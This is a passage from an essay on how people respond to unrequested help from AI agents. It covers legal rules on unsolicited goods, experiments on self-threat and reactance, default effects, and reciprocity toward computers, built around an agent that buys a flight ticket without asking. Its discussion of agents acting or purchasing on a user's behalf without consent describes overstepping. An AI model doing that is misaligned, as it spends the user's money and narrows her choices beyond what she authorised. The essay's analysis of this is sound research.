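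The American rule covers merchandise in the mail, while European law also covers digital content and services. Article 27 of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, headed *Inertia selling*, releases consumers from paying for these when a trader supplies them unsolicited in breach of the rules on unfair selling. Under the same article, a consumer's failure to respond does not count as consent.

Neither rule would excuse the woman from paying for her ticket, because the airline sold it to software that had her card and her permission to use it, rather than sending it to her unasked. The European rule would help her more if the agent's developer switched on a paid travel service she had never ordered and then charged her for it.

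Courts in England and America have also been reluctant to make people pay for services they never requested. In *Taylor v Laird*, an English case from 1856, a captain gave up command of a ship during an expedition on the river Niger, helped bring it home, and then claimed wages for that work. He lost because the ship's owner had never had the chance to accept or refuse his services. One of the judges, Chief Baron Pollock, said, "One cleans another's shoes; what can the other do but put them on?" The owner of the shoes uses the benefit only because the alternative is to go barefoot. A traveller who uses a ticket that she can't return is in much the same position.

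There are exceptions, most of which involve emergencies or silence.

- In *Cotnam v. Wisdom* (1907), the Supreme Court of Arkansas held that surgeons could charge a reasonable fee for operating on an unconscious man after a streetcar accident, although he died without ever agreeing to it.
- In *Great Northern Railway v Swaffield* (1874), nobody came to the station to collect a horse, so the railway company put it in a stable. The English court made the owner repay the cost.
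- In *Day v. Caton* (1876), a man in Massachusetts watched his neighbour build a wall partly on his land, which both could use. The court held that if he knew the neighbour expected payment and kept quiet, a jury could treat his silence as a promise to pay.

German law has a broader exception. Someone who looks after another person's affairs uninvited can reclaim the expenses if stepping in served that person's interests and matched their actual or presumed wishes.

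In the two emergency cases, the helper could not easily have asked first. This matters under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment* (2011), an influential summary of American law. Its general rule is that a person who volunteers an unrequested benefit cannot claim payment unless the circumstances justified acting without a contract. An agent that rebooks a flight while its user is asleep has a better excuse than one that could have messaged her and waited two minutes for an answer. But that excuse would only support a claim for reasonable payment or expenses, and the woman's own card has already covered the fare. The software has no money to recover and cannot go to court. If anyone could bring a claim, it would be the company that runs it.

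### Debts that people feel but do not owe

Even if the moral and legal arguments are right, people may still feel that they owe something. In advice to the public about unordered gifts such as ties and key chains, USPS (2019), the American postal service, warns that "Many people will feel guilty and pay for the gift", although they don't have to. The leaflet does not measure how many people pay, but sending the gifts makes commercial sense only if some do.

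The American statute also requires senders to attach a clear notice that recipients may treat the goods as a gift. Congress presumably thought some people would otherwise assume they had to pay. A user could likewise know that software has no claim on her and still feel uneasy about ignoring what it has done. The reply that nobody owes a machine anything is therefore less effective against the argument from cost, which is about feelings.

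### The company behind the agent

The cost argument covers only the software. The company behind the agent pays for the computers that run it and wants something in return, such as a subscription, data about the user, or loyalty. If the woman has signed up for a plan at $20 a month, she owes the company that money because of the contract, not the favour. She would owe the same amount in a month when the agent did nothing unasked. Data and loyalty are harder to classify, because a user may give them without thinking of them as a return for help.

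Someone can be free to keep a gift, owe nothing for it, and still give the sender what it wanted. The U.S. Postal Inspection Service's *Cut Out Crime this Holiday Season* describes "brushing", in which sellers mail people goods they never ordered and then write fake reviews in their names. Some of the parcels contain a QR code that leads to a website asking for personal information. The comparison with AI goes no further than this, since a company that openly offers an assistant is not running this kind of fraud.

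Whether users would feel indebted to the company is a separate question, and the research on people is mixed. The hotel linen experiment suggests that an organisation can get something back for a gift that nobody requested. If users react like the students in the shock game, those who believe the company is giving help away to win their custom might feel some pressure to pay but little warmth. They might also feel no pressure, since Belmi and Pfeffer found that people felt less obligated in organisational settings.

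Subscription figures could not show whether users renew out of a sense of obligation. If an assistant gets a user $300 back on a television and she renews her plan, she may be repaying the company, or she may be renewing because $300 is more than a year's subscription costs.

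## The view that unrequested help provokes resistance

The question of what the woman owes arises only if she accepts the ticket. On the resistance view, she may not want it, because unrequested help can feel like a criticism or an intrusion. She might cancel a good seat, or keep it and think less of the agent. That would be a problem for developers, who give their agents more initiative partly in the hope that people will use them more.

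Psychologists have described two mechanisms that could make people resist unrequested help: self-threat, which concerns how people see themselves, and reactance, which concerns their freedom to choose.

### Help as a criticism

The idea of self-threat comes from self-affirmation theory, which the psychologist Claude Steele set out in 1988. People like to think of themselves as good and capable, and they become defensive when something casts doubt on this. At work, much of that self-image depends on doing the job well and independently. A colleague who steps in before you have asked may seem to think that you can't manage, and the surprise adds to the threat. You can defend yourself by turning the help down, or by deciding that the colleague isn't very capable. Even someone who finds a colleague's draft useful may resent what accepting it implies about them.

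Asking for help can also be uncomfortable. In 1974 Broll, Gross and Piliavin gave people a difficult logic problem and a consultant who either offered help or waited to be asked. Those who asked for help liked the consultant less, which the researchers attributed to having to admit a lack of ability. Greenberg and Saxe found the opposite in their story about the borrowed library book. When the book was useful, students who had asked for it rated their liking for the classmate at 8.16 out of 10, compared with 7.46 among those who were offered it. They suggest the results differed because needing a consultant's expertise implied a lack of ability, while borrowing a book the classmate had by chance did not.

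If they are right, self-threat depends on the task as well as on who initiates the help. Few travellers would see a cancelled flight as a test of their competence, so the woman has little reason to feel threatened by her new ticket. She might feel differently if she organised travel for a living.

### A favour as pressure

Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance holds that when people lose a freedom they believe they have, or see it threatened, they try to restore it. If someone forces them into one option, they find the others more attractive. The reaction is stronger when the freedom matters more to them. For example, a traveller who was happy to choose between the morning flight and the night train could find the train more appealing once her AI agent has bought the flight.

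A favour can also restrict people less directly, by making them feel that they ought to return it. *Factors Determining the Perception of a Helper* (Chung, 1972) describes a 1966 experiment in which Brehm and Cole tested this. They told some participants that it was important to make accurate judgments and told others that it was not. They expected a favour to bother the first group more, because people who had to judge accurately would care more about being free of obligations. Compared with people who had received no favour, those who had received one were more likely to help when accuracy was unimportant and less likely to help when it was important.

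Brehm and Cole's result limits what we can conclude from Regan's soft-drink experiment. Regan's participants had no particular reason to avoid an obligation to the accomplice, and on average they repaid him. Brehm and Cole's result suggests that an unrequested favour can make people who want to stay independent less likely to help in return.

Brehm and Cole measured how many people helped, and inferred reactance to explain the result. The psychologist John Schopler argued instead that the favour went beyond what people would normally expect, so they concluded that the helper had his own reasons for doing it. If Schopler is right, people will mainly resist an AI agent's help when it surprises them, and a woman who set up an agent to look after her travel should not be very surprised when it rebooks a cancelled flight. If Brehm and Cole are right, she could resist even help she expected, provided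 she cared enough about staying free of obligation.

Chung also worked out that reactance theory and the norm of reciprocity conflict when someone has no way to return a favour. Under the reciprocity norm, they should like the helper more, because liking is all they have left to give, but under reactance theory they should like the helper less, because they are left with an obligation they can't discharge. The case is relevant to software because people have few obvious ways to repay it.

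To test this, Chung ran one experiment with 96 women and another with 96 men, all university students. A supposed fellow participant helped each student with a task. Chung varied whether the student could return the help, whether the help implied that the student was incompetent, and whether the helper stood to gain from it. None of these factors made much difference, and the students rated the helper favourably in every condition. These results count against both mechanisms, particularly self-threat, because even help that implied incompetence did not make students dislike the helper. However, the students may have been too polite to criticise someone who had helped them, and Chung measured how much they liked the helper, not whether they felt threatened or would accept help again.

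### Unrequested help between colleagues

More recent workplace research better supports the self-threat explanation. Harari, Parke and Marr (2022), in *When Helping Hurts Helpers*, compared requested and unrequested help in four main studies and a supplementary one. Recipients found unrequested help more threatening, especially when it came from someone of higher status. They were also less likely to accept it and thought less of the helper's performance and of their relationship with the helper.

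Two of the studies were experiments with a simulated workplace scenario, according to Maryland Smith Research's *When Helping Hurts the Helpers and How to Avoid It* (2021), an article from Marr's business school. In another, workers recalled their own experiences of helping. The last was a field study of consultants at a multinational professional services firm, so the finding does not depend only on imagined help. Both peers and bosses provoked the reaction, but not subordinates, whose offers of help do not seem to threaten anyone.

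An agent's effect may therefore depend on whether its user sees it as an assistant or as an expert. Whether the giver ranked above or below the recipient made little difference in Chen and Saxe's stories, but it matters a good deal for self-threat. A booking agent that seems like a junior assistant shouldn't threaten anyone, but one that seems to know the user's job better than she does might.

### ChatGPT and a colleague called Taylor

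Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, applied these ideas to AI. In their first experiment, 761 full-time workers in the United States imagined preparing a client presentation as part of a consulting team. In the scenario, they either asked for help or received it without asking, from ChatGPT or from a colleague called Taylor.

In the unrequested version, a message popped up while they were working. It began "Hey, let me help you with this", then told them to upload the data and promised to work on some ideas for the next project meeting. In the requested version, the worker opened the conversation with "Hey, can you help me with this?" and suggested uploading the data. The helper replied, "Of course, I would be happy to help." Taylor's messages had the same wording as ChatGPT's but came through Microsoft Teams. The unrequested help was an offer whether it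 came from Taylor or ChatGPT, because nothing would happen until the worker uploaded the data.

Participants then rated five statements about self-threat from 1 to 7, including that the helper made them question their competence, challenged their status or made them anxious. Four more statements measured how willing they were to accept the help.

| Helper and type of help | Self-threat | Willingness to accept |
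|---|---|---|
| Taylor, requested | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Taylor, unrequested | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT, requested | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT, unrequested | 2.70 | 4.91 |

Unrequested help was more threatening than requested help from either helper, but the difference was three times as large for Taylor as for ChatGPT. Harari and Amir report effect sizes as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in a rating that one factor explains, after setting aside the variation explained by other factors. Whether the worker had asked for help explained 6.1% of the variation in self-threat overall, 6.9% when the helper was Taylor, and only 0.8% when the helper was ChatGPT. The effect for ChatGPT was statistically significant but amounted to a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

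Self-threat was also low in absolute terms. Among participants offered unrequested help from ChatGPT, it averaged 2.70, well below the midpoint of 4, so on the whole they disagreed that the AI threatened them. They were less willing to accept the help than people who had asked for it, but their average willingness was still above the midpoint, at 4.91.

Harari and Amir argue that willingness fell because self-threat rose. In their analysis, each extra point of self-threat went with 0.42 points less willingness. ChatGPT's unrequested offer raised self-threat by 0.33 points, which would account for only about 0.14 of the 0.52-point fall in willingness. Most of the fall must have had some other cause, and Harari and Amir mention autonomy and control as possibilities. The experiment also didn't manipulate self-threat directly. A person who dislikes ChatGPT might report feeling threatened and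 also be unwilling to use it, without one causing the other.

Unrequested help also made participants less likely to recommend that their company keep using ChatGPT. Their ratings fell from about 66 to 57 on a scale that started at zero, and they expected ChatGPT to be slightly less useful. These two results are less informative because participants who had read about Taylor answered the questions about Microsoft Teams, so the comparison is between ChatGPT and a messaging service rather than between an AI and a person.

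### Why requested help from AI was more threatening

People who had asked for help found ChatGPT more threatening than Taylor (average ratings of 2.37 and 1.83). Which helper they had explained 2.1% of the variation in threat ratings, more than twice as much as whether people had asked for ChatGPT's help. When people had not asked for help, their ratings of the two helpers did not differ significantly.

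Harari and Amir suggest that norms of reciprocity protect people from feeling threatened when they ask a colleague such as Taylor for help, but not when they ask an AI such as ChatGPT. This interpretation may be right, but the questionnaire did not measure indebtedness or whether participants expected to do anything for Taylor in return.

Part of the gap between ChatGPT and Taylor could reflect the reputation of AI at work, which is a simpler explanation than reciprocity. One of the five statements about self-threat was that the participant was likely to lose status for having used the helper's ideas. In 2025 many workers might have agreed with this about ChatGPT because they thought colleagues looked down on people who used it.

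### A finished draft compared with an offer

The second experiment is more useful for deciding between the four views because it separates offering help from providing it. Harari and Amir preregistered the experiment and recruited a new sample of full-time American workers, 571 of whom passed the attention checks. The task was again to prepare a presentation, and the helper was an imaginary PowerPoint add-on called PPointAI. One group asked it for help. Another group received the same kind of pop-up offer as before, with the question "Would you like me to proceed?" added at the end. For the last group, PPointAI had already helped. Its message began "Hey, I took the liberty of helping you with this" and explained that it had used the worker's data to generate ideas and was attaching a draft presentation.

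| Average rating | Requested | Offered | Provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-threat (1 to 7) | 2.47 | 2.93 | 2.84 |
| Willingness to accept (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 4.88 | 5.08 |
| Expected usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.52 | 5.27 | 5.38 |

Both kinds of unrequested help were more threatening than requested help, although the type of help explained only 2.2% of the variation in threat. Offering was slightly more threatening than providing, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants did notice that providing involved more initiative, rating it 5.62 out of 7 for anticipating their needs, compared with 5.05 for offering.

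Offering and providing help may still differ in how threatening they are, even though the measured difference was not significant. Based on the published figures, the true average self-threat for offering could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 points lower than for providing to nearly 0.4 points higher. Asking permission may therefore reduce self-threat a little, but a large reduction looks unlikely.

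This result counts against reactance. If people mainly objected to losing their freedom to choose, software that "took the liberty" should have annoyed them more than software that waited for an answer, and they should have refused its help more often. Yet willingness to accept was, if anything, slightly higher for the finished draft, possibly because accepting the offer took more effort, since people still had to upload their data.

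However, the draft took away little freedom. A worker who ignores the attachment still has the presentation they were already writing. The draft is more like the held seat than the purchased ticket in the cancelled flight example. Neither experiment included an action that would stand unless the person reversed it, which is where reactance should be strongest.

Harari and Amir also acknowledge that the scenarios differed in how the helper presented its help, as well as in who took the initiative. "Let me help you with this" is a little pushy, while "happy to help" sounds gracious. A more tactful pop-up might have produced a smaller effect.

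### Competence, identity and other people's opinions

Other experiments on AI reached similar conclusions. *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive* (2025), by Diebel and colleagues, reports an online experiment in which people imagined getting help from an AI. Unrequested help lowered their self-esteem about their competence more than requested help did, and this made them less satisfied with the system. The drop in self-esteem was greater for people who knew more about AI. This suggests that the problem won't disappear as people learn how the technology works, though knowing about AI is different from having used an agent every day for a year.

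In *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks*, Goutier, Diebel and colleagues (2024) tested whether people react differently to unrequested help when a task is closely tied to their identity. In their experiment with 135 people, unrequested help made participants feel more threatened, and so less willing to accept it. The increase in self-threat was greater for tasks that were central to how people saw themselves. This fits the explanation that Greenberg and Saxe gave for their library book findings. The sample is small for comparing effects across two kinds of task, so the true difference could easily be larger or smaller. The same four researchers wrote both of these papers, and Harari worked on both the research with human colleagues and the research with ChatGPT, so the evidence comes from fewer independent groups than papers.

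An eager assistant could also change how other people see its user. In the video experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, participants generally favoured AIs that were less capable or less proactive. Some participants judged themselves as members of the team and others judged a coworker, and the benefit depended partly on who they were judging. With a less proactive AI, for instance, people rated job satisfaction higher for themselves than for a coworker. The study did not measure self-threat, but its results are consistent with the idea that users find an assistant harder to tolerate as it gets better at their job.

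Some researchers have found that people like initiative. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Whittaker and colleagues, whose participants preferred robot personas that took more initiative because they seemed energetic and upbeat. They also cite Kraus and colleagues, who found that proactive behaviour could make a system seem more competent and reliable. Peng and colleagues studied decision-support robots and found that people considered the most proactive robot inappropriate, and preferred one that guessed what they needed but let them check the guess. This conflicts with the PPointAI result, in which asking permission made no clear difference. The results may differ because a robot that narrows down someone's options raises different concerns from software that drafts their slides.

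### Office work and everyday errands

Harari and Amir chose a client presentation because other people judge it and it reflects on the person who made it. They accept that this may have produced more self-threat than a private or routine task. It may also have produced less than a specialised task such as programming. The result is weak evidence about how people respond to help with errands. An agent that finds a refund or moves a dental appointment casts hardly any doubt on its user's abilities, and many people would be glad never to do these things themselves.

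The participants also had no choice about PPointAI, which simply appeared, whereas people who set up Muse or a dot have chosen an assistant that speaks first. They have agreed to be helped in general, even if they have not requested any particular piece of help, which should make the help less surprising and less insulting. Few participants in 2025 would have had much experience of a chatbot that started conversations, so some of the self-threat could have been a reaction to unfamiliarity. Harari and Amir call for studies that follow people over time to see whether this reaction fades.

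All four experiments on self-threat or self-esteem with AI used imagined scenarios, and what people say they would accept can differ from what they accept when real software gives them a finished draft. The main measures were self-threat, competence-based self-esteem, satisfaction and willingness to accept help. They did not include indebtedness, so the experiments cannot show that people felt threatened instead of indebted.

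### Feeling threatened and indebted at once

There is good reason to think that obligation and resistance can go together, because Brehm and Cole's explanation of resistance requires a feeling of obligation. In their account, a favour restricts people's freedom because they feel pressure to return it, and they refuse to help in order to escape that pressure. If people feel no debt to software, an agent's favour would not provoke reactance in this way, though they could still object when the agent makes a choice for them.

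The prospect of owing a favour can also lead people to refuse help. In the shock game, guilt and obligation made students more likely to turn down their partner's help. This could also explain some of the fall in willingness that Harari and Amir found, particularly with Taylor, who would have given up time to help. We can't tell, because people who decline help to protect their pride give the same answer on the questionnaire as people who decline it to avoid owing a favour.

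Harari and colleagues found that unrequested help from coworkers was less threatening if the helper signalled that the relationship was balanced. In the Maryland Smith Research article, Marr suggests presenting the help as a return for the recipient's earlier help or as a favour they will return later. If this works because it removes an obligation, then obligation must be part of what makes unrequested help threatening. But "you helped me last month" also compliments the recipient by reminding them that they can help others, which could also explain why the help was less threatening.

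A better experiment would measure both self-threat and indebtedness after the same unrequested help, and would separately vary whether the task reflects on the person's ability and how much the help is worth to them. Self-threat should depend mostly on the task, and indebtedness on the value of the help. If an agent rewrote an important pitch for a consultant who was proud of her writing, she might well score high on both. If it got her a seat on a plane, she could feel indebted or feel nothing, but she would have little reason to feel that the help had made her look less capable.

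## The view that people keep what has already been done for them

The woman with the cancelled flight may have no feelings about her agent's help, though the debt and resistance views depend on her having some. Once the agent has bought the 6 a.m. ticket, she will fly at six unless she changes the booking, and people often don't. She might also keep the flight if the airline had moved her to it automatically, or if she had booked it herself a month earlier and forgotten why.

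This view draws on a large body of research into what people do rather than what they say they feel. Most of that research concerns subjects such as pension plans, organ donation and shopping, so applying it to AI agents takes some inference.

The view also applies to less of what agents do than it seems to. Researchers sometimes call it a "default" when a clinic books people for flu vaccinations, but anyone who ignores the appointment stays unvaccinated. Similarly, someone who does nothing keeps a ticket that an agent has bought but loses a seat that it has only held.

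### Why a ticket might stand

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) attributes the power of defaults to three mechanisms called ease, endorsement and endowment.

People may keep what has been done for them because undoing it takes effort. Suppose the woman's plane ticket is refundable, and she would pay $40 to be on the night train instead. If she can cancel with one tap, she will switch. If cancelling means an hour on the phone, and she would pay more than $40 to avoid that, she will fly. Neither decision is a mistake or involves a debt. If the ticket is non-refundable, taking the train also means paying a second fare, so she could sensibly fly even if she would have chosen the train at the start.

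The economist Choukhmane estimated that opting out would have to cost workers around $250 to explain why they stick with a default savings rate. This is the figure that makes Choukhmane's model fit their behaviour, not a fee anyone paid. Earlier estimates ran to thousands of dollars. Choukhmane's is lower because the model allows workers who save nothing now to make up for it later.

Endorsement means that people read the default as a recommendation. The agent has seen the woman's calendar, so she may take the purchase as a sign that the 6 a.m. flight is the sensible choice. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research by Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers, who found that defaults work less well when people distrust whoever set them. If she learned that the agent's developer earned a commission from the airline, she would be less inclined to treat the ticket as advice.

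Endowment is the tendency to value what one already has. People compare other options with their current position, and they mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. Now that she has the seat, the woman may think more about giving up a night in her own bed than about avoiding a 4 a.m. alarm. Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel found that people liked a policy more when it was arbitrarily labelled "status quo". Reactance would push her towards the night train instead. It is also unclear what she thinks she already has. If she still thinks of the cancelled evening flight as hers, the new ticket may look like a poor replacement.

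### How large default effects are

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons, covering 73,675 people, between a group that had to opt in to get something and a group that had to opt out to avoid it. In the 38 comparisons that involved a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by about 27 percentage points on average. If 40 out of 100 travellers would have asked for the 6 a.m. flight, an effect of that size would mean 67 took it when they had to opt out. Across all 58 comparisons, the average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83).

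The results varied widely. Defaults had a significant positive effect in 46 comparisons, no significant effect in ten, and a negative effect in two. Chance differences between samples accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Effects were larger for decisions about buying products or services and smaller for environmental decisions. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculated that people may hold their preferences as consumers less firmly. A plane ticket is a purchase, so defaults may be strong in the woman's case.

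They had two trained coders judge how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each mechanism, to find out which ones mattered. Defaults worked better where the coders saw more endorsement or more endowment, although the result for endowment weakened when the researchers accounted for some studies contributing several results. Ease made no detectable difference. This seems to count against the idea that the woman flies because cancelling is a nuisance, but few of the studies had varied how hard it was to switch. Outside the laboratory, that difficulty can vary a great deal. In Chile, people could once opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later they needed a notarised statement.

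### Corrections for unpublished results

If researchers tend not to publish failed experiments, the average published effect will be too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything, large effects were missing from the literature. They cautioned that such checks can mislead when results vary this widely.

Later corrections concern nudges in general, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. Mertens and colleagues (2022) estimated the average effect of a nudge at 0.43 standard deviations. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that allows for missing studies, and the average fell to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a decision, which include defaults, the average effect fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from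 zero to 0.43. They called the evidence on these nudges undecided.

This does not directly correct the figure of 0.68, which comes from a different set of studies. Structural nudges also include measures such as serving larger portions in a cafeteria. The correction is also disputed. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the estimates in the data are positive. The statistical model assumes that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average, so when that average is near zero, the model implies that a great many negative results went unpublished. But the data would look much the same if most nudges had small positive effects and a few had large ones. Even under the model that Maier and colleagues used, effects in the intended direction average 0.26.

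That criticism is fair, but a developer can't know beforehand which nudges will work, so an average of only the successful ones is too optimistic a guide. The research blog Data Colada rejects both the original and corrected averages, arguing that they combine results that cannot be compared.

Hu and colleagues (2025) pooled 14 earlier meta-analyses of nudges. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a paper on self-regulation that summarises their results, the average effect was 0.27 overall and 0.40 for structural nudges. One correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects reduced the overall average to almost exactly zero, though Hu and colleagues warn that such corrections can overcorrect. *Emotion Beyond Bias* also notes that nudges tested by two government units had about one-sixth of the effect reported in academic journals. That comparison left out changes of default,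 so it provides little evidence about a ticket that stands unless the woman cancels it.

Food research gives some reason to think that defaults work better than most nudges. *Small on average* (Busch, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 110 studies. Average effects were small, but changes to defaults and availability consistently worked better than information campaigns and labels.

A forecast of 27 points is therefore probably too high for a typical agent. But it is hard to believe that no default has any effect, because many individual studies found large effects.

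### Hurry, strong preferences and habit

Defaults seem to work best on people in a hurry. In the four experiments in *The Limits of Defaults*, and in a meta-analysis that added four pilot studies, the default had a larger advantage when people had little time to decide, and a trivial advantage or none when they had longer. A woman who learns about her ticket at 11 p.m. and has to leave for the airport before 5 a.m. is closer to the hurried group.

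Defaults have less effect on people with strong preferences. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites evidence that how much a nudge affects people depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours, but not on whether anyone tells them about the nudge. *Framing the Default* tested choices about changing jobs and taking medication, and found a weak to non-existent default effect. An agent is therefore unlikely to get someone terrified of flying onto a plane just by buying the ticket. People with mild preferences are more likely to go along with what the agent has done.

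People also undo defaults over time. Choi, Laibson and colleagues studied nine American retirement plans in *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024). Only 40% of workers whose savings rate was due to rise automatically let it rise on the first scheduled date, and more opted out later. Automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by just 0.6% of income, partly because many workers changed jobs and withdrew the money.

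An AI agent's good record also creates a risk that people will accept its later mistakes. In *Good Nudge Lullaby*, De Haan and Linde gave some participants good defaults and others random ones. Those who had seen good defaults were more likely to follow later ones, and did worse as a result. An agent sets new defaults for the same person week after week. If it has rebooked her flights well ten times, she may not notice that the eleventh ticket is to the wrong airport. This could happen even if she felt no gratitude or debt to the agent, because she would be relying on its record.

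### The case for fewer choices

Some designers have treated people's readiness to accept what has been done for them as an opportunity. *The Next Big Thing In Design?* (Shapiro, 2015) begins with the claim that "Choice is overrated". Shapiro, who ran the design agency Huge, had tried to buy the board game Monopoly on Amazon and found 2,767 versions. Shapiro proposed anticipatory design as the remedy.

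The idea builds on Barry Schwartz's 2004 book *The Paradox of Choice*, which argued that too many options leave people paralysed and dissatisfied. Quartz's *The next design trend is one that eliminates all choices* describes how Shapiro went further than Schwartz, from fewer choices to none. The idea also draws on the psychologist Roy Baumeister's concept of decision fatigue, that people decide worse the more decisions they have to make. The Long and Short's *Thinking ahead* explains that supporters hoped handing over trivial decisions would free up attention for important ones. The psychological evidence is weaker than they assumed. When Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd pooled experiments on choice overload in 2010, the average effect was close to zero, though it varied widely.

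An anticipatory service collects data about a person, predicts what she will want, acts on the prediction, and adjusts according to how she responds. For the cancelled flight, it might use her calendar and past bookings to predict that she still needs to be at the meeting, then make the purchase. Design Shack's *What Is Anticipatory Design, and How Do You Use It?* lists Shapiro's steps for companies, which start with what the brand enables people to do and move on to how much of it they can automate. It also raises the worry that the system will guess wrong.

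Default effects make the correction step unreliable. If the woman keeps the ticket because cancelling is a nuisance, the agent may record this as a preference for early flights and buy her another one next time.

Anticipatory design has a mixed record. Cerejo (2024) concluded in *Why Anticipatory Design Isn’t Working For Businesses* that it often disappoints in practice, and in UXPA Magazine blamed a misunderstanding of how people make decisions more than the limits of the technology. A diagram in the slides from a webinar by Cerejo (2024) shows ordinary software taking a person through steps A, B and C, automation removing B, and over-automation leaving only C. The purchased ticket is an example of over-automation, because the woman sees a result but none of the other flights or trains.

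### Control, narrowing and trust

Interviews and design studies suggest that people want help but don't want to give up control. *Experiencing the Future Mundane* (2024) asked people to react to an imagined future of media that adapts to its viewers. They considered control essential and preferred AI that helped them choose over AI that chose for them. One said, "I don't want to farm out my human experience in that way." In *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture* (2026), participants devised scenarios for robotic surroundings. They welcomed unrequested help with jobs such as adjusting the sunlight for plants or noticing an elderly person's fall, provided the system was competent. In many scenarios, though, they preferred to start the interaction themselves, often because they feared the system would misread them.

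Controlling an agent also takes work. *PrivWeb* (2025) studied privacy protection for AI agents that browse the web for people. Users disliked knowing what an agent was doing with their data when they couldn't control it, and the researchers concluded that this was worse for them than not knowing. But frequent requests for a decision were also a burden and defeated the purpose of having an agent. By that reasoning, telling the woman about a ticket she can't cancel could upset her more than it helps her, and messaging her about every fare the agent considered would make her switch it off.

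A service that keeps predicting from past behaviour may also narrow what people experience. A traveller whose agent always books planes may never find out that she likes night trains. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025) explores controls that let people add randomness to their recommendations or steer away from their usual tastes, and argues that the same person may want different kinds of personalisation at different times. These controls would help people who notice the narrowing, but someone who accepts each default may not notice it.

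Participants in the robotic surroundings study imagined trust growing gradually, almost as it does when someone trains a pet. *Proactive Computing* (2026) warns that wrong or badly timed actions can destroy trust quickly, and recommends that systems avoid risky actions when unsure. It also cites a review of 116 ways to measure trust in automation, including questionnaires, behaviour and bodily signals, so "trust" may not mean the same thing from one study to another.

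This research records what people say they want, but research on defaults gives reason to doubt that they will act on it. Someone who insists on control in an interview may still not cancel an unwanted ticket. The findings are evidence about control and trust, not indebtedness.

### Choosing not to choose

In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case for letting others decide. People have limited time and attention, and they may know little about a decision or not want responsibility for it. Someone who hands a decision to an expert, a spouse or a machine for these reasons has made a choice about how to spend her time. If a company or government then insists, in the name of her freedom, that she decide for herself, it overrides that choice. Sunstein regards this as a form of paternalism.

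Sunstein thinks asking people to choose makes more sense than setting a default when their circumstances differ widely, when they would learn something from choosing, or when whoever sets the default is ignorant or self-interested. Fitting the default to each person can reduce the problem of differing circumstances. An agent that knows the woman's calendar should do better than a rule that puts every stranded passenger on the next flight, but she still might not learn anything about her options, and the agent's developer might have its own interests.

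The argument is strongest if she has told her agent to rebook her whenever an airline cancels. She may know that it will sometimes pick a flight she would not have picked, and think this is worth it to avoid dealing with airlines. In that case, one unwanted early start does not show that the arrangement has failed. The argument is weaker if she merely installed an assistant whose developer had switched automatic purchases on. If she never found the setting, she kept a default without ever deciding to let the agent choose for her.

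### Separating defaults from debt

The default and debt views can both explain why the woman keeps the ticket, but they predict different responses to two changes.

| Change | If defaults explain acceptance | If debt explains acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling takes one tap instead of an hour on the phone | More people cancel | Little changes |
| The agent's message is warmer and mentions its effort | Little changes | Fewer people cancel |

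An experimenter could make neither change, either one, or both, giving four groups of travellers with the same ticket. The message would need careful wording. "I spent the night comparing flights for you" draws attention to effort, which made people feel more indebted to the colleague in the missed-bus experiment. "This is the best way to reach your meeting" is a recommendation, which could increase acceptance without making travellers feel indebted. The refund would also have to be the same in every group, or the experimenter would be changing the price as well as the effort.

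The message's wording should matter most when cancelling is easy. If cancelling takes an hour, so few people may do it that a sense of debt would have little visible effect. An experimenter who tested the warm message only when cancelling was that slow could wrongly conclude that nobody felt they owed the agent anything.

The first change tests only one of the three mechanisms. If people still keep the ticket when they can cancel with a tap, they may be treating it as advice or as something they own, or they may just like the flight. Having another group choose between the flight and the train before any purchase would show how many people wanted to fly anyway. The experimenter would also need to ask people directly whether they feel indebted, because a friendly message can make people like an agent without making them feel they owe it anything.

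Both views could be partly right. If many more people cancelled when cancelling was easier, and a warm message stopped a few of them from doing so, inertia would explain why most people accept the help and a social feeling would explain why some of the others do.

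## Do people repay machines that help them?

Inertia can explain why the woman keeps her ticket, but not why she would do anything for the agent afterwards, because returning a favour takes effort. Suppose the agent asks her to rate twenty itineraries a day after rebooking her. On the debt view, she should be more likely to agree because it found her a seat. If people feel they owe machines nothing, the seat should make no difference. But she might also agree because her ratings would improve the agent's suggestions, so a good experiment has to ask for something that doesn't benefit the person doing it.

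Researchers have run experiments like this since the 1990s, mostly with desktop computers and robots rather than language models.

### Colour comparisons for a computer

In *The Media Equation* (1996), Reeves and Nass argued that people follow the same social rules with computers as they do with each other. Researchers call this idea "computers are social actors" (CASA). *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop* (Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues, 2012) describes one of the original studies, in which people rated equally capable computers differently if one paid compliments. Participants in these studies generally doubted that they would treat a computer as anything but a tool. If both findings are right, people can follow a social rule with a machine while denying that it applies.

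Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, tested whether people apply the norm of reciprocity to computers. They randomly assigned 76 people to four equal groups. In the first task, a computer appeared to search the web for information the participants needed, and returned either very useful or mediocre results. In the second, participants could make as many colour comparisons as they liked, supposedly to help a computer build a palette that matched human perception. Half the participants did the second task on the computer they had just used, and the other half did it on an identical one.

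| Average among people who had received useful help | Same computer | Different computer |
|---|---|---|
| Colour comparisons completed | 11.0 | 5.9 |
| Seconds spent | 104.4 | 60.3 |
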